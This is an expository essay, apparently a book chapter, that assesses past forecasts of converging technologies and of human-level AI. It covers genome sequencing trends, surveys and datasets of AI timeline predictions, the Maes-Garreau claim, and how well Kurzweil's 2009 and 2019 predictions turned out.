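The idea of converging technologies gained official backing in 2002 with the report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce had sponsored the conference behind it, and two of the foundation's staff, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited it. They listed twenty visions, including fast links between brains and machines, and claimed that any of them could be achieved within twenty years with the right decisions and investments. A month later, CNET reported that some critics doubted such promises would ever come true, while others feared that very clever robots or modified organisms might do more harm than good.

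In *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, Bainbridge and Roco (2005) expected the fields to merge because DNA, the working parts of computer chips and the gaps between nerve cells are all between a few and a few dozen nanometres across. Tools and ideas for working at that scale in one field should therefore be useful in the others. The similarity in size is a good reason for the fields to share microscopes, but a weaker reason to expect them to progress together, because the methods that print a circuit on silicon don't work inside a living cell.

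In a survey in the same book, Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to the project when they expected each application. The median date was 2025 or later for nine of the original twenty visions, so even the contributors thought twenty years was too short for almost half of them. The median date for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

The contributors thus expected converging technologies to improve people's bodies and minds long before anyone could build an artificial brain. Vinge and Kurzweil expected superhuman or human-level machines within about thirty years, so the report supports their dates much less than its official status might suggest. In one chapter, the social scientist Bruce Tonn mentions the singularity and calls it debatable.

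### What the genome figures measured

Progress in genetics seemed to follow an exponential trend like Moore's law. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read the roughly three billion pairs of chemical letters in human DNA within fifteen years. Kurzweil recalled in *The 21st Century* that critics had calculated it would take 10,000 years at the speeds of the time. Scientists announced a draft in June 2000 and a finished version in April 2003, although the last 8 percent took until 2022. Kurzweil's chart showed the cost of reading one pair falling from over $10 to under a cent in ten years. At that rate, the cost of reading a whole genome fell from more than $30 billion to less than $30 million, halving about every year.

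Check Hayden (2014) wrote in *Technology*, a report on the $1,000 genome, that sequencing costs fell at about the pace of Moore's law for a while, then much faster from about 2007. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have been about $70,000 in 2022.

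The popular "Monsanto's law", named after the American seed and chemicals company, holds that the ability to "identify and use genetic information" doubles every 12 to 24 months. The Futurist took it from Stewart Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* and printed no data for it. The law assumes that identifying genetic information and using it grow together. Identification can be measured in DNA letters read or dollars spent, but there is no obvious unit for use.

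The Los Angeles Times (2005) listed the number of human genes mapped per year, along with the number of transistors on a chip, as doubling every eighteen months. Gene mapping could not have kept up that pace for long, because humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Mapping 1,000 in the first year and doubling the rate every eighteen months would cover all of them in about five years. The essay *Information theory and FOOM* gives a doubling time of 28 months for the number of known genes, but adds that the proteins from most "new" genes recombine parts that biologists already knew. Counting genes therefore exaggerates how quickly biologists were finding anything fundamentally new.

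Reading a gene is also only the first step toward controlling what it does. Researchers must then find out which variants matter and how they act in the body, change the right cells without harming others, and wait to see whether patients get better. None of these steps fell in cost nearly as fast as sequencing did.

Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease, is a genetically simple example because a single faulty gene causes it. Scientists identified the gene in March 1993, the month of Vinge's talk. No company reported a gene therapy that appeared to slow the disease substantially until 2025, and that trial had only 29 patients.

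Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). Reading DNA became a thousand times cheaper during the 1990s, while discovering a drug kept getting more expensive. In 2000, Kurzweil had inferred from the progress in reading DNA that medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year by about 2010.

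Biology was an even slower route to superhuman intelligence. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues reported that they had studied the DNA of three million people and found nearly 4,000 variants linked to how long people stay in education. A score based on the whole genome accounted for only 12 to 16 percent of the differences in schooling between people. Engineering a genius would require altering a great many genes, each with a tiny effect and probably with other effects too. The child would then need more than twenty years to grow up, so to be doing research by 2030, the end of Vinge's window, they would have to have been conceived before about 2010. Treatments for adults could in principle work faster, but no drug or gene therapy has made healthy people dramatically more intelligent.

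### Which biological forecasts came true

The table compares some of the dates from Bainbridge and Roco with the position in December 2026.

| Forecast | Median date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal AI adviser that many people carry with them | 2025 | Arrived, as chatbots on phones |
| Genetic control of people, animals and crops, with wide agreement on the ethics | 2030 | Some treatments and crops, no such agreement |
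| Fast brain interfaces that transform work and war | 2030 | Slow interfaces for a small number of patients |
| Drugs that cure mental illness with negligible side effects | 2030 | Not achieved |
| Affordable sequencing of each person's DNA, and so a full understanding of genetic differences in performance | 2035 | Sequencing arrived in the mid-2010s, understanding did not |
| Complete map of the connections in a human brain | 2050 | Achieved for a fruit fly |
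| Tiny robots that perform surgery deep inside the body | 2050 | Not achieved |

Most of these dates are still ahead, but the sequencing forecast can already be assessed. The contributors assumed that affordable sequencing would lead to full understanding. Sequencing became affordable about twenty years earlier than they forecast, but full understanding has not followed. Oddly, they also expected control over human genetics five years before affordable sequencing.

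Elon University's *Forward 150 / Back 150*, a collection of forecasts from 2000 to 2006, includes genetic profiling and human cloning by 2015. Companies were selling DNA profiles to the public by 2007. In 2013 scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, but nobody has produced a confirmed cloned baby. This is partly for legal and ethical reasons, as many countries ban reproductive cloning.

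Biologists have nevertheless achieved a good deal of what forecasters hoped for, usually later than they predicted. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 about RNA interference, which switches off a gene by destroying its messenger RNA. The first drug to use it won approval in the United States in 2018. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor that scientists had designed for his particular mutation in about six months. This is real control over a gene, but the editor only had to work in the liver, which doctors can reach fairly easily, and the disease had a single known cause.

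Brain interfaces have also improved, but they transmit data much more slowly than the forecasts required. Vinge wrote that even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, which is about 10 bits a second at roughly ten bits a word. Vinge was right that a slow link would be valuable, since this one is life-changing at a tenth of the lower speed he gave. But it restores a lost ability, and a healthy person can already communicate with a computer faster by speaking.

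He expected people with computers to outdo computers alone, but this has held up poorly in chess, the one field where he proposed a test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter tournaments. Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998, and for some years the teams beat the best programs. As the programs improved, the human partners had less and less to add.

### Computing helped biology more than biology helped AI

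Most of the help between these technologies has gone from computing to biology, rather than in every direction as the forecasters' account of convergence implied. This was already clear in the race to read the human genome, when the company Celera broke human DNA into about 27 million readable fragments and relied on computers to work out how they fitted together.

Protein structure is the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had worked out fewer than 200,000 of these shapes in half a century of experiments. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold, trained on those results, predicted many new shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

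AI has also begun to find drugs. It can shorten the search for a molecule, but doctors must still recruit patients for trials and wait for the results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs. In 2025 researchers reported a trial with 71 patients in which those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The drug is still in trials.

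Biology has helped computing much less than computing has helped biology. Early designers of neural networks borrowed ideas from research on nerve cells, including studies of the cat's visual system around 1960. But sequencing, gene editing and brain implants contributed almost nothing to the large language models of the 2020s. Biological computers have not replaced chips either. The Futurist reported in 2003 that Israeli researchers had made DNA computers that together performed a billion operations a second with 99.8 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, a thousand-step calculation would be correct about one time in seven.

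Nanotechnology has helped AI a great deal if the term covers ordinary chips. Bainbridge and Roco counted them because some transistors were already 50 nanometres wide. On that definition, the forecasters were right that nanotechnology would speed up AI, but the claim then adds nothing to Moore's law, which hardware forecasts already included.

AI has progressed without assemblers or gene editing, which supports forecasts like Yudkowsky's, in which computing alone was enough, though his own date has passed. It gives less support to the estimate of 2035 with both AI and nanotechnology "in full force". Even if AI were certain to reach that point by then, the chance of having both could be no higher than the chance of having nanotechnology. AI may help with the design, as Kurzweil expected, but chemists would still have to go from placing pairs of carbon atoms to running a factory of molecular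 machines in about nine years.

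## Personal estimates, surveys and studies of past predictions

Some forecasters based their dates on their own judgement rather than on a growth curve, a list of milestones or the price of computers. Nobody can check that judgement until the date arrives. Researchers have since collected dozens of these dates to look for shared biases, and others have surveyed specialists, hoping that many estimates together would be more accurate than one.

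### Clemmensen's ten years

Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who worked on data communications equipment, predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would happen within ten years. He had just written an essay on how it might happen, *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996). He expected the first superhuman intelligence to consist of one or more people working very closely with software on the internet. The computers would store data, calculate and present the results as moving pictures, like a flight simulator. The people would set goals, spot patterns and steer with a joystick and microphone. He thought that once this combination was modestly better at technical invention than the cleverest human, it would improve its own software and use every computer on the internet within hours.

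Clemmensen expected the singularity soon because he thought that the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough and that only the software was missing. But his essay has no estimate of how long the software would take, so it gives no reason to expect the singularity in ten years rather than thirty.

In July 2001, Clemmensen told the Extropians list in a message titled *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (Clemmensen, 2001) that he still expected the singularity no later than 2006. He also recalled advising another member to disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance, advice that would have applied to his own forecast until 2005.

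He defended the date more fully the following January in *Re: We're stuck with each other* (Clemmensen, 2002), where he called it arbitrary but said he still believed it. He argued that everyone else who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, towards his, but Good and Moravec had both moved theirs later. He also argued that the singularity might need only a single breakthrough, and that growing computer power kept reducing the size of the breakthrough required, so a small group could bring it about without warning. This may be true, but if there is no warning, nothing observable in 2002 favoured 2006 over 2020. Another member, Robert Bradbury, replied in mock despair that an esteemed extropian had made an arbitrary prediction (Bradbury, 2002, in *Singularity and AIs*).

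The ten years ended in May 2006 without a superhuman intelligence. That month, a member of another mailing list, SL4, asked Yudkowsky what to do about irresponsible predictions in general. He answered in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (Yudkowsky, 2006) that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it".

Clemmensen was more accurate about the technology than about the date. He thought software on networked computers was a more likely route to a singularity than assemblers, genetic engineering or brain implants, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are software of that kind. But companies built them through AI research, which he had expected to be slower than combining people with computers.

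### Yudkowsky's changing windows

Yudkowsky was just as confident in the 1990s, and his dates changed more often. In October 1997 he wrote in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (Yudkowsky, 1997) that the most probable year was 2008. He supposed that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for every year that passed. The expected wait was 25 years in 1995, and if the date kept moving at the same rate, the wait would shrink by two years every year and reach zero in about 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" but found it strangely compelling. The calculation treats a change in opinion as progress towards the event, so it would give an earlier date if people merely became more optimistic.

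In the same message he gave two-to-one odds that the singularity or the end of the world would come within two years of "Big Money" starting to pour into the effort. If spending on AI counts, that condition was met by 2024, when technology companies were investing well over $100 billion a year. Neither event had happened two years later.

Yudkowsky later recalled that for some time he would have given a range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and he had widened it until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. Widening the range was sensible, because people usually make such ranges too narrow, but he had only intuition to judge how far to widen it, and the original guess also came from intuition. The singularity did not occur in either range. Smigrodzki reported in *When Singularity?* (2002) that Yudkowsky's range in January 2001 was 2008 to 2025, which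 has also passed.

He also wrote that 2005 was his target date, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him $100 million a year. Nobody did, so the missed date is weak evidence about his judgement. Because the date was a target in a plan that depended on funding, anyone who collects forecasts has to decide whether to count it.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of dates like these. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had paid for a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it.

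Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave an even chance. If the forecaster gave a date only for superhuman AI, he used it unchanged. The midpoint rule turns Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, a year that Vinge never named. AI Impacts later pointed out that midpoints also put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people who say them probably mean much the same.

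The predictions clustered, with 34 of the 95 putting AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose a date close enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong during their careers.

Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away aren't always biased, though. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. However long they have waited, they will give it an even chance of arriving within about the next 23 years. AI Impacts makes the general point in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed. But this reasoning justifies an unchanged forecast only if the forecaster has learned nothing in the meantime about how hard the problem is.

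Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding. The result was a mistake, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). Grace noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction. One of its entries was "expert authority", which mostly meant that an expert had given no reasons or that somebody else had relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

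Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. The table combines his percentages with medians that AI Impacts calculated from an edited version of the same data. "AGI researchers" are those who work directly toward artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
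|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 percent | 8 percent | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13 percent | 50 percent | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six others since 2000, but their predictions differ by decades. AGI researchers may have believed that human-level AI was close before they became experts, because people who believe this have more reason to spend a career on it. The gap therefore doesn't show that they know something the others don't.

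Sotala (2016), in a reply also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that experts are still poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He cited their disagreement with one another, the number of failed predictions, and psychological research on when people develop real expertise. The disagreement is the strongest evidence of the three, because it implies large errors no matter when AI arrives. Experts' predictions were commonly fifty years apart, and if one expert says 2025 and another says 2075, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

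The psychological argument is that experts become good at judging things when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may never find out, and won't get many attempts. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that mainly needs time and money from work that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate the first kind fairly well, but the timing of a new idea is much harder to predict.

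The 2014 paper also describes a case in which the forecasters with stronger credentials were wrong. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and expected a small group to make significant progress on machine intelligence in two months. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to computing, argued in the 1960s that the field was much further from its goals than its leaders believed. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a careful observer at the time should have trusted the scientists, even though Dreyfus turned out to be right.

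### How optimistic the early forecasters were

AI Impacts used a cleaned version of the same collection to test the common belief that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines in twenty years ever since the 1950s. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, survey averages, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and adds some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Half of the forecasters thought that human-level AI would more likely than not exist by 2037.

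AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years ahead. For any given number of years, the share of people expecting AI within that time differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The probability of that happening by chance is one half to the sixth power, or 1.6 percent. The early optimism was therefore probably real, but the evidence for it in this collection is only six predictions.

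Armstrong and Sotala had also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with their whole collection. They found that the two were spread in much the same way, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are bound to be short ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 15, 25 and 35 years. By 2012 the failures would be the 15-year and 25-year predictions from 1980 and the 15-year predictions from 1990. Two thirds of the failures would be 15-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. So a match between the failed predictions and the whole collection can't show that people went on forecasting in the same way.

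Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original documents for Open Philanthropy and concluded that the enthusiasm of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. A favourite example is the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and jobs that require dealing with others face to face, so he thought many jobs would not be worth automating by 1980.

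Another often-cited prediction comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Marvin Minsky of MIT supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky was optimistic in his own writings, and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

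The people whose predictions became famous were evidently more hopeful than their colleagues. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. No such machine existed by 2022, so about three in five were too optimistic, though those who said more than 50 years can still be right.

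After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the collected forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Statistics from the collection therefore mostly describe a few groups of people willing to name a date, and many of the futurists read one another's work.

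### Do people predict the singularity within their own lifetimes?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that some of her colleagues had a more personal reason for the dates they predicted: they hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

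Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, tried to repeat the exercise with predictions of the singularity. From this he proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar pattern.

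Kelly's evidence was thin. He found that half of the forecasters expected the singularity before they died, provided that they lived to be 100. A 40-year-old forecaster would fit this by naming any year in the next 60, a range that covers most seriously proposed dates. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would turn 97 in 2045, so his forecast of that year fits Kelly's version of the claim but is 27 years too late for Maes's.

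Critics also found errors in Kelly's list. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his estimate over the whole century and beyond, and 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was the early end of a range. It gave 2070 for Minsky, who had also said five to 500 years. It left out Turing and Good, perhaps because they had not used the word "singularity". It gave Kurzweil's date correctly as 2045, but that date did not suit the list's purpose, because he expected technology to extend people's lives well before then.

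The larger collection gives the claim little support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. A simpler count used each person's earliest prediction and assumed that everyone would live to 80. Of those predictions, 19 placed AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 27 placed it later.

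In another test, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and the number of years they expected AI to take. The correlation would be close to −1 if everyone predicted AI for the year of their own death, because older people would then give much shorter times.

These results concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* says the pattern might still hold for predictions of mind copying or the singularity, where the forecaster has more at stake. Maes may well have been right about the people she knew, but nobody can check this without her data.

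### What surveys of researchers found

AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. For example, AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed gave a median of 2062, against 2051 in the public statements. Public statements lean towards early dates because researchers who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to publish a prediction, though a survey can still reach them.

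*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys on human-level AI since Michie's. For one of the most cited, Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. About 170 people replied. They included 29 of the most cited researchers in the field, according to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017). Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 percent chance of such a machine by 2022, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

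They also asked how soon a machine that greatly surpassed people would follow. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore doubted that an intelligence explosion would be as fast as Good or Yudkowsky imagined. These answers also mean that 2040 is not their date for the singularity, though people often quote it that way.

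AI Impacts ran larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Survey | Milestone | Median date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most human professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 |
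| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes this century |

Without its condition, the date in the last row would make the panel seem more confident than it was. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone has a 70 percent chance of arriving this century, and that half of that chance falls before 2050. The forecaster's median is 2050 if the milestone arrives this century, but the overall chance of its arriving by 2050 is only 35 percent.

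The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters were only three years apart, but this agreement is less impressive because both groups had followed the same news about AI.

### Why the answers move

The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do so for every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be nearly the same. A commenter on the forum post *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* called the 69-year gap strange and said anyone citing the survey should mention it. One possible reason for the gap is that the question about occupations led people to think of particular jobs, including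 those hardest to automate.

When AI Impacts asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, people gave earlier dates than when it named a year and asked for the chance. Someone with a settled belief would give matching answers to both questions, so most respondents probably had no such belief and worked out an answer on the spot, starting from the number in the question.

Recent progress also changes the forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the median date by which machines could do every task moved thirteen years earlier. Individual forecasters have changed their dates by more. Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's 2018 median for human-level AI as 2070. By February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence around 2030.

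Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something, but those who have already allowed for likely progress should be surprised in both directions about equally often. A shift of thirteen years in about one year suggests that many researchers had not seriously expected programs like ChatGPT so soon, or had not thought about the question until they appeared. It also makes the next shift hard to predict, so the median of 2047 is best read as what researchers thought in late 2023.

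A survey can earn more trust if it includes events that happen soon enough to check, as the 2016 survey did. The median respondent expected AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian students, in about 2050. AI systems were outscoring them on its problems by the end of 2025. Respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. The researchers were decades too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, so shifting all their dates by the same number of years would not have corrected them.

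## Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions as a test of his method

Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045) are still in the future, but he also made well over two hundred predictions for 2009, 2010 and 2019, most of them in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He based them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that his predictions for 2029 and the singularity appear to share the same justification, so the older predictions are a fair test of both.

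Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions test more than his projections of computing power. He could not derive forecasts about schools or warfare from computing trends alone, so he had to guess what people would do with better computers. He had to make the same kind of guess to get from the amount of computing he projected for 2045 to a singularity.

### His own grades and other people's

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 and that 102 of them, or 94 percent, were correct or nearly so. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) had divided the predictions into 147 and graded 115 as correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He called the other 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. Adding these to the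 correct ones gives 127, or 86 percent.

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures and ignored the rest, which can make any forecaster look bad. Grading every prediction avoids this problem, preferably with someone else doing the grading. Stuart Armstrong, who also studied the dates that people gave for human-level AI, organised this twice. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers took part directly, and a separate group took part through the volunteering website Youtopia.

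In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. Each volunteer received 105 statements in random order, according to *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. The results in the table come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, with the two "true" grades combined into one category and the two "false" grades into another.

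| Graded by | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94 percent | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42 percent | 12 percent | 46 percent |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30 percent | 13 percent | 57 percent |
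| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24 percent | 10 percent | 67 percent |

The first four rows concern the same book's predictions for the same year, yet the number of predictions ranges from 108 to 172. How a grader divides the text affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for a prediction that most people would call wrong. Splitting can also lower his score, because one mistaken assumption may produce four false statements in a row. Another reader checked some of the predictions, required every part of each one to be right, and put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent.

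The volunteers were mostly readers of internet forums, not specialists, so they may have missed products that existed. But they would have had to make about 75 such mistakes to explain the whole difference between 42 and 86 percent.

No group tried to measure how surprising each prediction was in 1999. The two predictions for 2019 that scored best were that society would still have an underclass and that privacy would remain a major issue despite strong encryption. The second was a good forecast, but neither is evidence for accelerating returns. Armstrong thought getting about half of the ten-year predictions right was respectable, but he criticized Kurzweil's "very poor self-assessment".

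### How the wording decides the grade

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute. In 2005 Kurzweil told a conference that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. This was literally false, but it could also be read loosely as a forecast that smaller devices would take over much of what computers do. That was already happening when he said it, as BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

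In the 1999 book, Kurzweil similarly predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He graded this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets or clipped them to their sleeves. He cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on a person's desk, and he expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer.

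Kurzweil defended his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by pointing to its exact wording. He had written only that such displays would exist, and some American soldiers were using them. This reading is fair, but it makes the prediction modest. Rennie objected that Kurzweil accused his critics of reading too literally while relying on precise wording to defend himself.

Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips and translating telephones by 2009. Whether he was right depends on what counts as common use. He defended the chip prediction by pointing to image sensors and stacked memory. Rennie cited a forecast from a market survey that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest of the chip market. Kurzweil conceded that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009,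 but several translation apps were on sale by December. An app that has been on sale for a few months is hardly in common use. Both technologies became common during the following decade, so "too early" describes these predictions better than "correct" or "false".

Kurzweil has a stronger case than his critic on supercomputers. He predicted a machine capable of 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second) by 2009. The fastest computer at the end of that year reached about 1.8 petaflops, and a critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, which reached that peak speed in 2012. His prediction was eleven times too high for 2009 but only about three years early, and the error in years matters more when the aim is to date an event.

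### Errors by subject

The next table adds some of his other predictions, most of them from the 1999 book, and sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Prediction | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1,000 buys a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Right, with a graphics card |
| Computing | $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) buys the computing power of a brain | 2019 | Not yet, by his figure for the brain |
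| Speech and language | People create most text by dictation | 2009 | Not yet |
| Speech and language | Translating telephones in common use | 2009 | About ten years late |
| Health | Medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year | About 2010 | Not achieved |
| Nanotechnology | Carbon nanotube circuits are widespread | 2019 | Chips are still silicon |
| Economy | American growth continues without interruption | To 2019 | Recession from late 2007 to mid-2009 |
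| Virtual reality | Fully convincing artificial touch is widely available | 2019 | Not achieved |

Kurzweil did best on computing power, where his law applies most directly, but even those forecasts got worse over the longer period. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected that in 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's money would match it. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this forecast with an Apple workstation that cost more and was over a thousand times too slow. The comparison is a little unfair, because $6,000 would have bought five good graphics cards, which would have fallen short by a factor of about 300 in ordinary arithmetic, or about 40 in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. In 2025, $6,000 worth of graphics cards still fell short.

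His forecasts about software have proved more accurate than those about new materials. By 2019 programs could transcribe speech and translate ordinary conversation well, which few people would have expected in 1999. He also expected that by 2019 computers would devote most of their work to neural networks and genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. He was early about neural networks and wrong about genetic algorithms, but most experts in 1999 would have dismissed both forecasts.

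The volunteers who graded the 2019 predictions agreed unanimously on only five, and rated all five false. Each was about making people feel physically present with someone elsewhere, or able to touch them. Kurzweil had also expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019, but neither did until the pandemic forced offices and schools to close in spring 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person, a preference that can't be predicted from a curve for the price of computing.

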